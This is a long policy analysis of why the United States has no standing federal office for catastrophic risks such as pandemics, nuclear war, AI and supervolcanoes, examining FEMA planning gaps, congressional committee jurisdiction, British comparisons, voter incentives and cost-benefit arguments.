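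Damaged equipment could make an outage longer, and the United States relies on imports of large power transformers. The annex describes several industry programs for sharing spares. One requires participating companies to sell their spare transformers to another member after an event such as a terrorist attack. Another keeps equipment in warehouses for companies that pay to subscribe. These programs are useful, but the companies designed them for their members, and the annex names no one responsible for deciding whether the country as a whole has enough spares.

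Food is the largest gap. The only decision the annex lists for the food and agriculture sector is whether to authorize disaster food benefits. The Department of Agriculture's other duties in the plan include food safety, the health of livestock and crops, and economic research. FEMA can also buy meals through existing contracts, but only if suppliers have meals to sell.

Other federal food plans mostly address different problems. FEMA's guidance on chemical incidents treats contamination as the main likely danger to food, and the lead agency varies with the incident. An older federal plan, the *Food and Agriculture Incident Annex*, relies on experts and surveillance systems to detect unusual patterns early. Neither would help much in a year when the country grew too little food, as could happen after a nuclear war or a supereruption.

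Officials could choose someone to take charge once a food crisis had begun, and FEMA's general response plan has a section on determining a lead agency. By then it would be too late to build up stocks or prepare other ways of producing food.

A plan can go out of date even when it has an owner. The outage annex is dated January 2025, but its list of industry partners comes from a December 2016 web page. It also assigns duties to the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which Congress turned into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2018. An independent reviewer would probably have noticed these errors, but so would a careful editor at FEMA.

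FEMA can fill the gap in food planning under existing law, without a new body. The 2022 Act requires a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, which the U.S. Code defines to include goods, services and activities necessary to protect civilians. FEMA could write the food part with the Department of Agriculture. This duty has no deadline and no staff, but Congress could fix this by giving FEMA a deadline and a few more planners.

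Comparing spending across hazards is harder to assign to an existing agency, because every agency that knows a hazard well also has a budget to defend. The White House budget office is the most serious alternative to a new body. It has no hazard program of its own to defend, but it would need experts who stay long enough to understand these risks. The need for this comparison is the strongest part of the case for a standing body, and it supports a small office that compares risks and checks plans, not one that runs the response.

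### Doubt or obstruction

The United States may therefore lack a standing body partly because some people reasonably doubt that it needs one. If so, removing the political obstacles would not be enough to create one, because supporters would still have to persuade those who think existing offices can do the work.

Congress dropped the committee from the 2022 bill and kept the assessment, which fits both explanations. Lawmakers who wanted an assessment but thought the committee was useless would have made that change. But doubts about a committee would not explain the other edits that seemed to protect territory, such as removing the Federal Reserve chair.

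What federal agencies told the Senate panel about the bill between August and October 2022 would be the best evidence of whether officials had real doubts or were protecting their own authority. Those with real doubts would probably have argued that the proposed committee would duplicate other work or could not compare the risks reliably, and they might have suggested an alternative. Officials protecting their authority would have asked the panel to remove their own agency or programs from the bill. Records of talks between homeland security and armed services committee staff could show who asked for the October version and why.

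Officials' actions since then are also evidence. Anyone who believes that existing offices can do this work should want FEMA to finish the annex on basic needs and the White House to use its risk register when it writes the budget. If people who opposed a new body also resist these steps, doubt about the body cannot be their only reason. If they just never get around to them, the more likely explanation is that rare disasters are a low priority for them.

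## How committee jurisdiction in Congress blocks a cross-hazard office

A standing body would need a statute, and nearly every bill has to get through a committee first. Congress divides its committees by subject, so one handles public health, another the armed forces, and another the space program. A bill about all of these doesn't clearly belong to any one committee. In the House, several committees may have a right to consider it. In the Senate, it normally goes to one, whose members may know only part of the subject.

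### How a bill reaches its committees

House Rule X assigns subjects to committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, most of the rule's wording comes from precedents that Congress codified in 1946, and it still has overlaps and omissions. The rule describes broad policy areas instead of agencies, so even an ordinary subject can belong to several committees. For example, the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles road construction, Energy and Commerce handles vehicle safety, and Appropriations decides annual spending.

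The Speaker has the formal power to refer bills, but the House parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the daily decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* describes a process that usually runs as follows:

1. The parliamentarian reads the bill and identifies every committee with jurisdiction over any of its provisions.
2. The Speaker names one of them as the primary committee, which is responsible for the bill's main subject, and sends the bill to the others as additional committees. Each gets the whole text but should act only on its own part.
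3. The primary committee decides whether to take up the bill. It rarely faces a deadline.
4. If the primary committee reports the bill to the House, the Speaker usually gives the additional committees a deadline. Any committee that misses it loses its chance to act.
5. The Speaker can also send the reported bill to a further committee, always with a time limit.

Until 1975 the House could send a bill to only one committee, even if the bill covered several committees' subjects. It began requiring a primary committee in 1995, according to the *Rules of the House of Representatives*.

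The Senate still prefers to send a bill to a single committee. Under the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, a disputed bill goes to the committee whose subject "predominates" in it. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021) explains that this is usually the subject that takes up the most text, although any tax provision sends a bill to the Finance Committee. Sending a bill to two committees ordinarily requires unanimous consent. Since 1977, the majority and minority leaders have been able to propose it jointly, but they had apparently never done so by 2021.

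A senator can also skip the committees by objecting at the right moment, which puts the bill straight on the Senate's calendar. But the bill would probably still need the relevant committees' support to come up for debate.

Referrals also set precedents, so a committee that receives one bill on a subject has a claim to the next. In the House, even a mistaken referral sets a precedent unless someone corrects it. A chair who lets another committee take a minor bill on catastrophic risk could lose more important ones later, so chairs have a reason to fight over bills that would otherwise hardly interest them.

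### How committees delay, narrow or drop a bill

The simplest way to stop a bill is for the primary committee's chair never to schedule a vote. A committee can also approve a bill and then delay the formal report that would let it move on, as happened with the FEMA bill of 2025.

Committees can also demand changes in return for their cooperation. In 2007 the House Homeland Security Committee had to remove important provisions from a bill setting policy for the whole Department of Homeland Security before other chairs would let it proceed, according to *Turf Wars* (O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues, 2015). That account needs some caution because everyone who wrote it worked or had worked for the committee, which stood to gain from a change in the rules.

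The Atlantic Council's *Future of DHS Project*, a 2020 study by two analysts at the Washington think tank, found that committees may leave needed provisions out of a bill before it is introduced, to keep it within their own jurisdiction. They fear that another committee would otherwise stop the bill, load it with additions or insist on a weak compromise. Nobody can count the omitted provisions, because they never appear in a published text.

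The closest precedent for a cross-hazard office is H.R. 2356, a bill from the 2011–2012 Congress. It would have restored a White House adviser on biodefense, a post that existed under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush but not Obama, and required agencies to write a joint plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The House sent the bill to six committees: Homeland Security, Transportation and Infrastructure, Foreign Affairs, Energy and Commerce, Science, and Intelligence. Only Homeland Security met to amend and vote on it. The bill then went eight months without action and expired when the Congress ended.

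O'Hara and colleagues blamed the bill's failure on the five other committees. Divided jurisdiction did give the bill more places to stall, but the Speaker can set a deadline for additional committees once the primary one has reported a bill. House leaders might therefore have been able to save this bill, but they apparently did not think it worth a fight.

*Stopping the Chaos* (Rosenzweig, Carafano and McNeill, 2010), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that an earlier bill on biological threats had to go through eight House committees.

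Committees also compete over which agency should get a new responsibility. The federal government kept a list of 75 dangerous biological agents, although experts thought that only a dozen or so needed the closest attention. A bill to rank the agents failed. Bob Graham, a former senator who had co-chaired a commission on weapons of mass destruction, explained why in the Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force's *Task Force Report on Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight* (2013). The committees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services could not agree on which department should manage the list. Graham said that a committee overseeing the Centers for Disease Control would want that agency to get the work so that the committee could oversee it.

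The same problem would be worse for an office covering five hazards. Putting it in the health department or FEMA would favor the committees that oversee that agency. A White House office would avoid that choice, but every committee responsible for one of the hazards might then worry about losing influence over its agencies.

### Routing a cross-hazard bill

Suppose a member introduces a bill to create a permanent White House office for pandemics, nuclear war, AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The office would assess these risks, review the agencies' plans and advise on relief after a catastrophe. The table matches each part of the bill to the committees with the strongest claim under the chambers' rules. The parliamentarians would base the referral on the bill's exact text, so a real referral could differ.

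| Part of the bill | House committee and its subject | Senate committee and its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the office | Oversight and Government Reform: reorganizing the executive branch | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs: organizing the executive branch |
| Pandemics | Energy and Commerce: public health and quarantine | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions: public health |
| Nuclear war | Armed Services: defense; Foreign Affairs: relations with other countries | Armed Services: defense; Foreign Relations: treaties |
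| AI | Science, Space, and Technology: research and technical standards; Energy and Commerce: interstate commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation: science and technology policy |
| Asteroids | Science, Space, and Technology: NASA and outer space | Commerce, Science, and Transportation: civilian space programs |
| Supervolcanoes | Natural Resources: the Geological Survey | Energy and Natural Resources: public lands |
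| Relief after a catastrophe | Transportation and Infrastructure: federal management of emergencies | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs: FEMA |

Seven House committees could claim part of a bill to create a cross-hazard office. The Homeland Security Committee might also claim a part if the bill gave duties to the Department of Homeland Security, as might the Intelligence Committee if the bill gave duties to the intelligence agencies. Oversight and Government Reform would probably be the primary committee, because the bill's main purpose is to create an office. The other committees would wait for Oversight to act and then have a limited time to propose changes to their own parts.

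In the Senate, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs would probably receive the bill alone. The drafters could influence this by giving more of the text to one subject. If two thirds of it dealt with pandemics, for example, the health committee would have a better claim. The other four or five interested committees would not formally review the bill, but they would still have influence. Oleszek noted that a Senate committee writing its own bill usually consults any committee whose subjects the bill touches, and that without some agreement the bill would probably remain on the calendar.

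The House and Senate would then have to agree on one text. Agreement is harder when their committees have different jurisdictions, as a former homeland security official told the Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force. The office would still need yearly funding from the Appropriations Committees.

On July 28, 2022, the House referred H.R. 8574, McCaul and Titus's companion to the Senate bill, to Transportation and Infrastructure as the primary committee and to Foreign Affairs as an additional one. The next day, Transportation and Infrastructure referred it to its subcommittee on emergency management, and there is no record of further action.

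H.R. 8574 covered nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and the other hazards, yet Energy and Commerce, Armed Services and Science did not receive it. Even when a bill names a hazard in a committee's field, the committee seems to receive it only if it creates new duties or powers in that field. H.R. 8574 would have left the agencies' existing programs alone. Giving an office power to correct agencies' plans or influence their budgets would probably let more committees claim jurisdiction over the bill, so sponsors have to choose between a stronger office and fewer committees.

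The outcome is weak evidence of whether the two committees opposed the idea, because the sponsors introduced H.R. 8574 only five months before the Congress ended. In the Senate, the companion bill went to a single committee, which approved it within six weeks.

The referral does not include the House Homeland Security Committee, even though FEMA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee has most of the jurisdiction over FEMA in the House, and the Atlantic Council described the Homeland Security Committee's jurisdiction over it as "very limited". The secretary of homeland security sends the report required by the 2022 Act to four committees, and the House Homeland Security Committee is not one of them.

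The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted in 2002 to keep FEMA out of the planned homeland security department, according to O'Hara and colleagues, and in 2025 it voted to take FEMA out of the department. Its members may sincerely believe that FEMA works better as an independent agency, but that position also helps the committee keep the jurisdiction it has long held over FEMA.

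### The evidence from homeland security

Congress has already tried to adapt its committees to a department with many missions. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the September 11 attacks, recommended that each chamber choose one permanent committee to oversee homeland security. The Commission called this one of the most important and most difficult of its 41 recommendations. It observed that members value their committee assignments almost as much as the map of their district.

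Both chambers created or renamed a committee for homeland security, but they let the older committees keep most of their powers. McCaul, who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, complained about this to the House Rules Committee (2014). In November 2020, six former secretaries and acting secretaries of the department, who had served under three presidents, asked again for consolidation. As of October 2021, consolidation was still the only major recommendation of the commission that nobody had carried out, according to *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021), an article on the political science website Good Authority.

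Critics usually illustrate the problem by counting the department's overseers, and their counts have ranged from the 80s to about 120. The commission found that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. Rosenzweig and colleagues reported a rise from 86 to 108 by 2010. The highest figure, 119, comes from the department's legislative office, which listed the groups it dealt with in the 2011–2012 Congress. Only 92 of these were committees and subcommittees, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014), which campaigned for consolidation. The other 27 were caucuses, commissions and similar groups, most of which have no power over bills.

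These totals also give the same weight to a committee that met with the department once and one that met with it hundreds of times. The legislative office counted 1,650 hearings, briefings and meetings with House committees in those two years. The Homeland Security Committee accounted for 47% of them, Appropriations for 22%, Transportation and Infrastructure for 6%, and Agriculture for less than half of 1%. The two equivalent leading committees in the Senate accounted for about 74% of the total there. Oversight was therefore much more concentrated than one would expect from the figure of 119, although a committee with few meetings can still hold up a bill.

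The department still spent about 66 working years answering questions from Congress in 2009, at a cost of $10 million, according to the Sunnylands-Aspen task force. That is a lot of staff time, but a small expense for a department with a budget of tens of billions of dollars a year. Delayed and contradictory legislation is the more serious complaint.

Representative Michael McCaul blamed divided jurisdiction for holding up several bills, including H.R. 5390, which would have turned part of the Department of Homeland Security into a cybersecurity agency (Defense Daily, *Committee Jurisdictions Hindering Cyber, Other Homeland Security Bills, McCaul Says*). McCaul was not a neutral judge of the cause, since his own committee had approved the bill and would have gained from consolidation. Still, the Atlantic Council found that creating the agency took almost ten years despite broad agreement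 that the country needed it. Congress created it in 2018, which suggests that divided jurisdiction can long delay a new body without preventing it.

House committees have also tried to settle their differences by agreement. In 2017 and 2021 they signed memorandums promising to coordinate on homeland security "to the maximum extent practicable". Good Authority found that they kept their separate pieces of oversight anyway. Such an agreement can explain how committees understand Rule X but cannot override it.

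Members of Congress rarely give up power voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a House chairman: "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." Some members also defend overlapping jurisdiction on its merits. Henry Waxman, a senior Democrat, warned in 2004 that a single committee tends to get too comfortable with the agency it oversees. Lamar Smith, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said in 2011 that Congress had meant to create "purposeful redundancy". Two committees may notice different mistakes, which would be useful for hazards nobody has much experience with.

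### Whether more committees give Congress more influence

Waxman's argument implies that more overseers should mean closer control. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) examined the related question of whether agencies overseen by more committees pay more attention to Congress or to the president.

Researchers surveyed federal executives and program managers about 2007 and 2008, when President Bush, a Republican, faced a Democratic Congress. Of the 6,690 people they contacted, 2,225 in 128 agencies answered at least some questions. Respondents rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees each had over their agency's policy, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency. The researchers subtracted each person's rating of the committees from their rating of the White House, which gave a scale from −4 (Congress dominates) to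 +4 (the White House dominates).

Officials at agencies overseen by more congressional committees reported that Congress had less influence relative to the White House. Having three or four committees rather than one or two was associated with a shift of 0.22 points toward the White House, about a third of a standard deviation. This comparison controlled for the agency's political leaning, the number of policy areas it worked in and its importance to Bush's agenda. The link was weaker among officials within the same agency, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

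Clinton and colleagues checked whether more committees had become involved because the White House was already taking control, and found little sign of it. They could not tell whether disagreement among committees or the effort of coordinating them explained Congress's weaker influence, although their limited evidence pointed more toward coordination. The study covers officials' perceptions during a single Congress, so it cannot establish that adding a committee to an agency's oversight would reduce Congress's influence. Its estimate across agencies was only about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one.

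In the survey, officials at the Department of Homeland Security reported an average of seven or eight active committees, far fewer than the count of 108. The department's total could be higher than this average because different officials may deal with different committees, but few officials can have answered to dozens of committees.

If the result applies to a catastrophic risk office, seven committees together would have less control over it than one or two might have alone. The president would then control the office in practice and could neglect it without facing a united response from Congress. A committee chair who expects this has less reason to work to create the office.

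### Subjects that no committee owns

Overlap between committees is better known, but committees can also leave an issue uncovered, which Good Authority calls "underlap." This happens when no committee has authority over the issue, or none recognizes that it does. In 2020, for example, the homeland security department's intelligence office circulated reports about journalists to officers deployed in Portland, Oregon, and Congress provided little oversight.

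Each hazard in the table has a committee, but neither chamber's rules give any committee the job of comparing hazards to judge whether the country spends too much on one and too little on another. Loretta Sanchez, a member of the House Homeland Security Committee, made the same point about her own field when she told the Sunnylands-Aspen task force that everybody knows a little but nobody looks at the whole picture.

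The House came close to assigning such a job in 2005, when it made the Homeland Security Committee permanent and gave it jurisdiction over "overall homeland security policy". But David Dreier, who chaired the Rules Committee, assured other members that this phrase would not take bills away from their committees. By 2015 the House had referred only one bill on the basis of that phrase, according to O'Hara and colleagues. A new committee on catastrophic risk could also be given a broad title but few bills.

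Sharing responsibility can also create a gap. Clinton and colleagues described a committee's incentive to leave oversight to others when several share it. Under the 2022 Act, four committees are supposed to receive the report. If it is late or thin, each can assume that another will complain. The duty to write an annex on civilians' basic needs is even easier for all four to forget because it has no deadline.

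### Ways around the committees

Large reorganizations have passed despite these rules. When Congress created the homeland security department, House leaders gave a temporary select committee the final say over the text. Twelve other committees could recommend changes, and nine held meetings to amend the bill, but the select committee rejected Transportation and Infrastructure's proposal to keep FEMA out of the department. The Speaker and a majority of the House could use the same method to create a catastrophic risk office. They would have to care enough about it to overrule their own committee chairs, as they did in 2002 under the pressure of a recent attack.

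Committee jurisdictions can change, as they did in the House in 1974, 1980, 1995 and 2005. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee also put homeland security spending under a single subcommittee, which weakens the argument that expertise is too scattered to bring together.

For a small office, the annual defense bill is a more likely route. The Armed Services Committees lead on the bill, but it often includes provisions in other committees' jurisdiction. Chairs exchange letters in which one committee lets a provision proceed without giving up its claim to the subject, and several committees can send members to the negotiations between the House and Senate. Because these practices protect their jurisdiction, committees have less reason to block the provision. The 2022 Act became law this way without either House committee acting on H.R. 8574.

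Other committees can still ask for changes before they agree to let a provision into the defense bill, which may explain some of the cuts to the catastrophic risk proposal in 2022. The bill also leaves less time to debate each provision, which may help a modest proposal but makes an ambitious one harder to defend.

Committee jurisdiction better explains what kind of body Congress creates than why it fails to create any. An office for a single hazard has a natural committee to support it, and a reporting requirement threatens hardly anyone, but a permanent office with a say over many agencies has neither advantage.

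### The United Kingdom without these committees

If committees were the main obstacle, we would expect a country whose committees have less power over legislation to have a strong central office for extreme risks. Britain is a useful comparison because the government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable. Parliamentary committees can question ministers and criticize departments, but they usually cannot stop a government bill by refusing to schedule it. A prime minister can also create or reorganize a unit in the Cabinet Office without passing a law.

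Britain does more about emergencies at the center of government than the United States does. It keeps staff in the Cabinet Office and publishes a National Risk Register, based on a classified assessment, that compares many kinds of emergency by likelihood and impact. But no congressional committee prevents an American president from doing something similar, as President Trump showed in 2025 when he ordered a risk register.

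The British arrangement, however, does not meet all four tests for a standing body. The Cabinet Office units have staff and a broad remit, but they have no statute of their own to prevent a prime minister from closing or merging them. Britain also lacks the independent office that the House of Lords committee proposed.

The register is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Its 2023 edition gives the likelihood of attacks over two years and of most other events over five, whereas the 2022 Act calls for estimates over 30. At the rate in the RAND study, the chance of a supereruption in five years is about 1 in 3,000, so a minister deciding what to fund before the next election could reasonably put floods first every time.

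British ministers could have created the office the Lords committee proposed without bargaining with any committee chairs, but they chose not to. Removing the committee system in Congress would therefore probably not be enough to produce a standing body in the United States.

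## Why preventing rare disasters wins few votes

British ministers and members of Congress work under different rules, but both have to win elections. A politician who spends money to prevent a rare disaster asks voters to pay now for a benefit they will probably never notice. Politicians who expect no thanks from voters for this work have little reason to fight committee chairs over a new office.

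### The odds within one term

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of at least one disaster in n years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Suppose also that a federal program would halve the yearly risk to 0.5%. The table shows how often the program would make a difference.

| Period | Chance of disaster without the program | Chance with the program | Chance that the program prevents one |
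|---|---|---|---|
| House term (2 years) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Presidential term (4 years) | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Senate term (6 years) | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| 30 years | 26% | 14% | 12% |

In a House term, there is a 98% chance that no disaster would have happened even without the program. There is a 1% chance that one happens despite the program, and voters may then decide that the program failed. In the remaining 1% of cases, the program prevents a disaster, but voters can't tell, because a prevented disaster looks the same to them as one that was never going to happen.

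The program could still be worth the money. If it cost $1 billion a year and the disaster would cost $500 billion, halving a 1 percent annual risk would save an average of $2.5 billion a year. But by the next House election, two years later, the government would have spent $2 billion, and a member who voted for the program would almost certainly have no visible benefit to show voters.

A member who stays in Congress for 20 years has an 18% chance of being in office when the disaster happens. The odds are also better for an office that covers several hazards, since five unrelated hazards at 1% a year each give about a 10% chance of at least one disaster in a House term. However, some hazards in the 2022 Act, such as supereruptions, are much less likely than 1% a year.

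### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters reward preparedness. It combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage in nearly every US county. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families and local governments. Preparedness spending included flood control, emergency planning and grants to reduce future damage.

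The researchers tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual over the previous three years. Counties differ in many ways that affect both disasters and votes, so the researchers compared each county with itself in other elections, removed the national swing in each year, and allowed for the damage the county had suffered and its previous vote.

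An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

Relief paid to individuals won votes, but relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not, so voters seem to have responded to money they received themselves. This is discouraging for anyone proposing a catastrophic risk office, which would not give money to voters.

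Healy and Malhotra found little support for two other explanations. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting earlier spending. Voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though the president could have claimed credit for them. The researchers had no data on media coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

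They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by only about 0.1%. But damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, far more than the government spent on preparedness, so this reduction was worth $7.37 per dollar spent on preparedness within four years. Savings in later years brought the total to about $15, after allowing for interest and for projects wearing out.

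The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about $3 to about $27, but even the low end is a good return. It is also an average, and a government that does the most urgent projects first would get less from the next dollar.

Federal spending shifted from preparedness toward disaster relief, which voters rewarded. Before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief, and before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents. Votes may not be the only reason, since several large disasters between 1989 and 1992 also expanded the federal role in relief.

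The study is mainly about presidents, but Congress would have to create a standing body. A preliminary check of Senate elections also showed no sign of voters rewarding preparedness, though the estimates were too imprecise to settle the question.

One program suggests that voters can reward preparedness when they see it. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic share of the presidential vote in their counties rose by about 1.9 points relative to other counties. Healy and Malhotra considered this only suggestive because the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways the two researchers could not measure.

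### Whether voters oppose prevention

Later research also found that relief wins votes. Political scientists estimated that federal aid after the 2002 Elbe flood in Germany raised the governing Social Democrats' vote share in the affected areas by about 7 percentage points, at a cost of about €63,000 per vote.

Voters may also punish the president's party for the damage itself. Healy and Malhotra (2010) found in *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* that the party lost votes where tornadoes caused economic damage. That should give presidents some reason to prevent damage, although in the county study the effect of damage was too small to distinguish from zero.

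The most disputed claim is that voters don't want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short pointed out in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that Healy and Malhotra had measured election results rather than opinions. Gilens and his colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. When respondents had to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes.

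People often give pollsters the answer that sounds responsible, so Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that these opinions were real. Many respondents brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it, and support for it held up after they read arguments for putting relief first. The researchers also found that disaster prevention measures in a national database of ballot measures passed as often as others.

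They also reinterpreted an earlier survey by Bechtel and Mannino, in which people divided $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. Bechtel and Mannino had set out to explain public opposition to preparedness, but the median respondent gave 48% to preparation, a far larger share than the government spends on it.

Both sets of findings can be true. Researchers can tell survey respondents what a candidate has done about floods, but real voters may never hear about it. Relief follows an event already in the news, while a stronger levee attracts little attention until a flood tests it. According to a study described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), opposition to such spending also came from missing or mistaken information rather than from inexperience with disasters.

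Politicians may be misinformed as well. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have no reason to publicize prevention work, so voters don't learn about it and can't reward it.

This makes the electoral obstacle look less permanent than the 2009 results suggest. But Gilens and colleagues asked about disasters involving weather and disease, which most people have lived through or seen on the news. Public support for spending on levees may not extend to an office that studies supervolcanoes.

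### Disasters that nobody remembers

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener tried to explain why people neglect the rarest disasters. He started from the familiar "tragedy of the commons", in which each person gains by taking more of a shared resource, such as fish, until little is left. Societies can learn to solve that problem because they see the stocks shrink and can try different rules. They get no such practice with rare catastrophic risks, and Wiener calls the mishandling of these risks the "tragedy of the uncommons".

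Wiener described two habits of mind that reduce public concern about rare disasters. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a supereruption. They also become numb to large numbers, so a warning about five billion deaths may not feel much worse than one about five million. He added that the threat of blame or punishment is weak when the disaster might destroy the courts and voters who would impose it.

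The public tends to worry more than experts do about most dangers that people have experienced. Wiener argued that experts worry more than the public about the rarest catastrophes. In that case, an elected official will hear about these risks from specialists but seldom from constituents.

He also warned that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, for example, might create new dangers. Such tradeoffs are a reason for someone to consider the hazards together, but also for legislators to distrust simple demands for action on any one of them.

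Psychology probably does more to explain why voters don't ask for disaster prevention than why they might oppose it. Gilens and colleagues reviewed evidence that people discount the future less when thinking about environmental policy than about their own money. Someone who never thinks about supervolcanoes might still approve of spending to prepare for them if asked.

### The cost-benefit argument

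Many advocates of reducing existential risk hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They emphasize the generations that would never exist if humanity died out. Two researchers sympathetic to longtermism have argued that governments don't need to accept it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending. Their calculation runs as follows:

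1. They take published estimates of the risks over the next 100 years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade.
2. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
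3. They propose measures that include better protective equipment, monitoring water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. That reduction would save an average of at least 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
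5. They reduce this by 7% a year because the benefit comes later, which leaves $646 billion. About $510 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

The benefits therefore exceed the costs even with cautious assumptions. With the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are about 20 times the costs if the measures cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points.

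The 0.1-point reduction is the step with the least evidence behind it. The researchers defend it by imagining 1,000 worlds like ours and noting that the measures would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one. The spending would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, or one thirtieth of the total risk they estimate. Nobody has measured the actual reduction, though one of that size sounds achievable.

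The risk estimates are also open to dispute. The calculation assumes that every full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, though the death toll would depend on how much smoke blocked the sun and how well countries could feed themselves afterward. More than half of the total risk comes from AI, and that estimate dates from 2020. But the benefit depends on how much the measures reduce the risk, so a lower starting risk would defeat the argument only if it made a 0.06-point cut implausible.

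By the same method, an office that cost $10 million a year would justify its budget if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by about 1 in 6 million. Cost is therefore a poor objection to such an office. However, nobody could check whether an office had achieved so small a reduction, and because nearly any office would pass this test, passing it doesn't show whether this one would do anything useful.

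Congress also has no obligation to use cost-benefit analysis, which federal agencies apply to regulations. Legislators can approve or reject spending regardless of the result. The $400 billion would cost about $1,200 per American over the decade. On the researchers' cautious figures, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe, although it might also reduce smaller disasters. Even if it did prevent a catastrophe, voters could not know that it had saved them.

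Disagreement among experts gives legislators another reason to wait. Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary so widely that a member of Congress who doesn't want to spend money can find a respectable source for a low estimate.

The two researchers accept that politicians have little incentive to act, but hope advocates can change this by making the danger more vivid to the public. They advise against asking governments to adopt longtermism, because it could require heavy sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not support that for long. The narrower argument avoids this problem, but a legislator who accepts it still has to find votes for a benefit nobody can see.

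### No organized constituency

A program can do well with little public attention if a smaller group cares about it a lot. Farmers know how much they received for a lost crop. A flood-control project protects particular homes and brings construction work to a district. NASA has research centers and contractors in many states, so members of Congress who care little about asteroids may still defend the agency's budget.

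In the three years before the 2004 election, federal spending on natural disaster preparedness was $0.53 per person, down from $1.59 before the 2000 election. Adding grants for firefighting raises the 2004 figure to $3.55. Healy and Malhotra attributed that increase to terrorism after the September 11 attacks, but it probably also helped that every district has fire departments that could ask for the money.

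A catastrophic risk office would have no comparable group behind it. At $10 million a year, it would cost each American about three cents, and its staff would be too small to matter to any district's economy. Everyone would benefit if it prevented a catastrophe, so no particular group has much reason to organize for it. Nonprofits such as Global Shield can make the case to congressional staff, but they can't promise many votes.

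A small proposal needs a constituency less than a large one does. Few groups would organize against a cheap office, and sponsors got the 2022 Act through Congress without a public campaign. The lack of defenders may matter more later, when a president leaves the office empty or an appropriations committee looks for something to cut.

### Stated concern and votes in 2026

A catastrophic risk office would have to compete with the concerns voters reported in polls before the 2026 midterm elections. In the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), the economy came first, and clear majorities in both parties also considered the future of democracy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the top three issues in Gallup's polling. *Voters want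 the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that voters of both parties wanted Congress to concentrate on those two issues.

On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for everything else, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

These polls ranked issues but did not measure how likely people think human extinction is or how much it worries them. Someone could be seriously worried about nuclear war and still vote based on grocery prices, especially if neither candidate had mentioned nuclear war. The results are therefore good evidence that catastrophic risk was not voters' top priority, but poor evidence that voters don't care about it.

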